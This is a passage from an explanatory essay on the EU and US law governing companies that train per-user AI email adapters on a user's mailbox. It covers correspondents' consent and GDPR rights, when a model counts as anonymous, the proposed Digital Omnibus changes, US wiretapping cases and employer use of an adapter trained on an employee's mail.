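The EU's ePrivacy Directive also protects email by barring outsiders from intercepting or storing communications "without the consent of the users concerned". The plural "users" suggests that both the sender and the recipient must agree. Lawyers dispute whether this protection continues after an email has arrived, so it applies more clearly to an assistant that reads new mail in transit than to one that trains on an archive.

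Priya also has a right to know that a company is using her data. Article 14 of the GDPR generally requires a company that obtains someone's personal data from another source to inform that person within a month. A company training on Sam's mailbox would therefore have to contact everyone mentioned in it, unless it could show that this was impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB says companies may use that exception only when they fully meet its conditions.

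Priya's other rights, and any opt-out, are of little use if she doesn't know about the training. She can object to processing based on legitimate interest, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. She can also demand erasure, for example if the processing was unlawful. The EDPB suggests that companies wait between collecting data and training on it, and offer an unconditional opt-out, so that people can act in time.

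No court or EU regulator appears to have decided whether a company may train a per-user adapter on a mailbox with only the owner's consent.

### When a trained model still contains personal data

If the company deletes Priya's email after training, her rights over the adapter depend on whether it still contains information about her. According to the EDPB, a model is not automatically anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in its weights. The GDPR applies if someone could extract that data by means they are reasonably likely to use.

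For a model to count as anonymous, two risks must be insignificant for every person in the training data: that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, and that the model could reveal it in response to a query, even by accident. Regulators should consider what both the company and outsiders could do, and they can accept less testing for an internal model than for one that anybody can download. The EDPB lists differential privacy and tests for memorisation and membership inference among the relevant evidence.

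An email adapter could easily fail this standard. In the Enron experiment by Al Sahili and colleagues, a single training email was often enough for the model to reveal a phone number when prompted with the words before it. A former colleague with a copy of the thread would have those words, though a stranger might not.

Sam's own data is a simpler case. According to the EDPB, a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to mimic their voice cannot be anonymous, because its purpose is to reproduce something about that person. The same reasoning should apply to an adapter trained to write and decide as Sam does, so it would contain Sam's personal data even if nobody could extract an email from it.

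If the training was unlawful, a regulator can order the company to erase part of the training data. If that is not possible, the regulator can order it to delete the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. A company would struggle to argue that deleting a per-user adapter was disproportionate, because the adapter serves one person and is quick to retrain without the disputed emails.

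These standards may soon become more detailed. In July 2026 the EDPB published draft guidelines on anonymisation, with consultation open until 30 October. Ravia and Hammer, in *EDPB Adopts Landmark Guidelines on Anonymization and Web Scraping for Generative AI* (2026), describe them as the intended replacement for a 2014 opinion by the board's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party. Under the draft, anonymisation is judged by whether anyone could single out a person's record, link it to other data or infer something about them, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026), published by Iceland's Data Protection Authority.

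### The proposed change to the GDPR

The EU may make it easier to train AI without consent. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would let companies cite legitimate interest as the legal basis for training AI on personal data. The member states' draft of 15 April 2026 opposed the new article allowing this, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on 21 October they agreed on a negotiating position that includes a version of the article, now called Article 88bis.

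The change would affect a company's legal basis less than some of the reaction suggests. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) points out that many companies already rely on legitimate interest, and that they would still have to weigh it against the interests of the people affected. Those people would also keep the right to object. The privacy group noyb disagrees, arguing in *AI* that the text would make companies' interests prevail almost automatically. KIberblick's reading seems closer to the text, which refers to the existing article with the balancing test, but regulators might still take the new article as a sign that they should usually accept AI training. As noyb points out, the rule would also cover people who, like Priya, have never been customers of the AI company.

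The rule on health data would change more. KIberblick reports that training data could contain sensitive information if it was there only incidentally and not collected on purpose. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. Priya's illness might count as incidental in a mailbox that Sam connected for help with email. But a company that trains on whole mailboxes knows they will contain health data, so the negotiators may need to clarify whether the exception still applies.

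Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* notes that, under the Commission's proposal, legitimate interest would not be enough where other EU or national laws explicitly require consent. If the final text keeps this limit, the ePrivacy Directive could still require consent for reading emails and other messages in transit.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has to adopt its own position before negotiations can begin, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects that in February 2027. Agreeing on a position may be difficult, since Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found the groups in Parliament still far apart in early October.

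### Intercepting email in the United States

The US has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so disputes about mailboxes have mostly involved wiretapping law. The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting electronic messages but allows it if one party consents, unless the purpose is a crime or a civil wrong. If Priya emails Sam, Sam's consent normally allows a company to read the message. California and several other states require the consent of all parties, so the company may also need Priya's consent there. Damages in California can reach $5,000 per violation.

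It also matters when the company reads the email. Federal courts have generally held that interception happens only while a message is in transit. Once the message is in Sam's mailbox, another federal law, the Stored Communications Act, allows a provider to disclose its contents if either the sender or the recipient consents. Training on old mail is therefore legally safer than analysing new mail as it arrives, although both can expose the same facts about Priya.

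The main test of these rules was *In re Google Inc. Gmail Litigation*. Gmail users, and people who had emailed them from other services, sued Google for scanning emails to target ads and build profiles. Google argued that scanning was part of an email provider's ordinary business and that everyone involved had consented. In September 2013 Judge Lucy Koh let most of the claims proceed. She found that scanning for ads was not necessary to deliver email, and that people had not consented to it merely by writing to a Gmail address.

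In March 2014, however, Koh refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class. Some of them might have known about the scanning from Google's disclosures or the news and kept sending emails, so a court would have to examine consent person by person. That made the case far less valuable, and it ended without a decision on whether the scanning was legal.

A similar case against Yahoo shows how the two consent rules differ. In August 2014 Koh dismissed the federal wiretapping claim because Yahoo's users had agreed to the scanning, but let people who had written to those users pursue a claim under California law. Yahoo later settled by agreeing to analyse emails for advertising only after they had reached the mailbox. For someone in Priya's position, Yahoo would still analyse the same email, but slightly later.

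Newer suits concern AI. In January 2025 a LinkedIn customer sued the company, alleging that it had shared private messages to train AI models, but dropped the case nine days later, after LinkedIn denied the claim. In November 2025 the plaintiff in *Thele v. Google* alleged that Google had turned on its Gemini assistant in Gmail, Chat and Meet without users' consent, violating California's wiretapping law. Responding to similar claims online that month, Google said it had not changed anyone's settings and did not use Gmail content to train Gemini. Neither the LinkedIn case nor the filing of the *Thele* complaint established what the law allows.

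*Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a ruling about phone calls, may be more useful. Callers to several companies' customer service lines objected to a Google AI tool that processed their calls. Google argued that it was merely a tool of the companies the callers had chosen to speak to. A federal judge in California let the case continue because Google was allegedly able to use the calls to train its own models. Other judges have required evidence that a provider actually used the data for itself. Under either approach, an email company has a better defence if its contract and design allow it to train only Sam's private adapter.

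No US court appears to have decided whether a correspondent in a state that requires all parties' consent can stop a company from training an assistant's adapter on emails the user has already received.

### In a work account

Suppose Priya sent the same email to Sam's work address. Sam's employer normally decides how the account is used, so in the EU it is responsible for the data and cannot rely on the household exemption. Sam's consent would rarely be valid because employees cannot easily refuse their employer, so the employer would probably rely on legitimate interest and have to inform Sam. Using the information about Priya's illness would still require an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR.

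Personal messages remain protected at work. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an engineer whose employer had dismissed him after reading messages on his work account, including some to his fiancée and brother about his health and sex life. The court found that the Romanian courts should have examined whether he had advance notice of the monitoring and whether the company could have used a less intrusive method. Training a model on every message in an account would raise the same issues.

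American employers have more freedom. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), a federal appeals court held that an insurer had not violated the Stored Communications Act by searching an agent's email on its own system. Many employers also have staff accept a policy that allows monitoring. Accepting such a policy may count as consent from Sam, but Priya has not agreed to it.

When Sam leaves, the employer traditionally keeps the files but loses Sam's skill in handling them. A trained adapter lets the employer keep part of that skill too. The employer might keep using it to decide which suppliers get a quick reply, or to draft emails in Sam's style to people who believe they are still dealing with Sam. Managers could ask it how Sam would have handled a dispute and treat its guess as evidence of what Sam thought. Sam probably could not take a copy to a new job, because it might contain the employer's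 confidential information.

The employer also has a reasonable case, since it paid for the work, owns most of the business records and needs continuity when people leave. A successor may already read Sam's old emails to learn how Sam dealt with a supplier. But a successor learns slowly and makes their own decisions, while the employer could run many copies of the adapter for years and use them to replace people who do the same job.

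Existing rules cover only parts of this problem. In 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined Selectra €80,000 over backups of a sales agent's mailbox, which the company had used in a legal dispute with the agent. Keeping an adapter trained on such a mailbox could raise similar objections, particularly if the adapter reproduces the emails. In California, a law in force since January 2025 restricts contracts that let a company replace someone's work with a digital replica of their voice or likeness. The contract has to describe the intended uses reasonably clearly, unless a lawyer or union negotiated it for the person. The law does not cover a model that copies only the judgement shown in someone's writing.

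If the employer sells the business, the adapter may go with it. The EDPB expects a company that uses a model containing personal data to check whether the developer trained it lawfully. Under the GDPR, Sam could ask the old employer or the buyer what data it holds about him or her, and object to that company continuing to use the data. Former staff may need to make such a request to find out that a model exists.

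That route could become harder. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that found the Digital Omnibus would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights at work. The member states want to make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive requests, though KIberblick notes that the Council's press release leaves open how far this would go.

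No court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether an employer may keep using a model of a former employee's judgement. Until one does, Sam's best protection is a written agreement, made before training starts, that states what the employer may use the adapter for, who may query it and when the employer must delete it. The agreement should also exclude personal threads from the training data, since Priya will not be involved in negotiating it.
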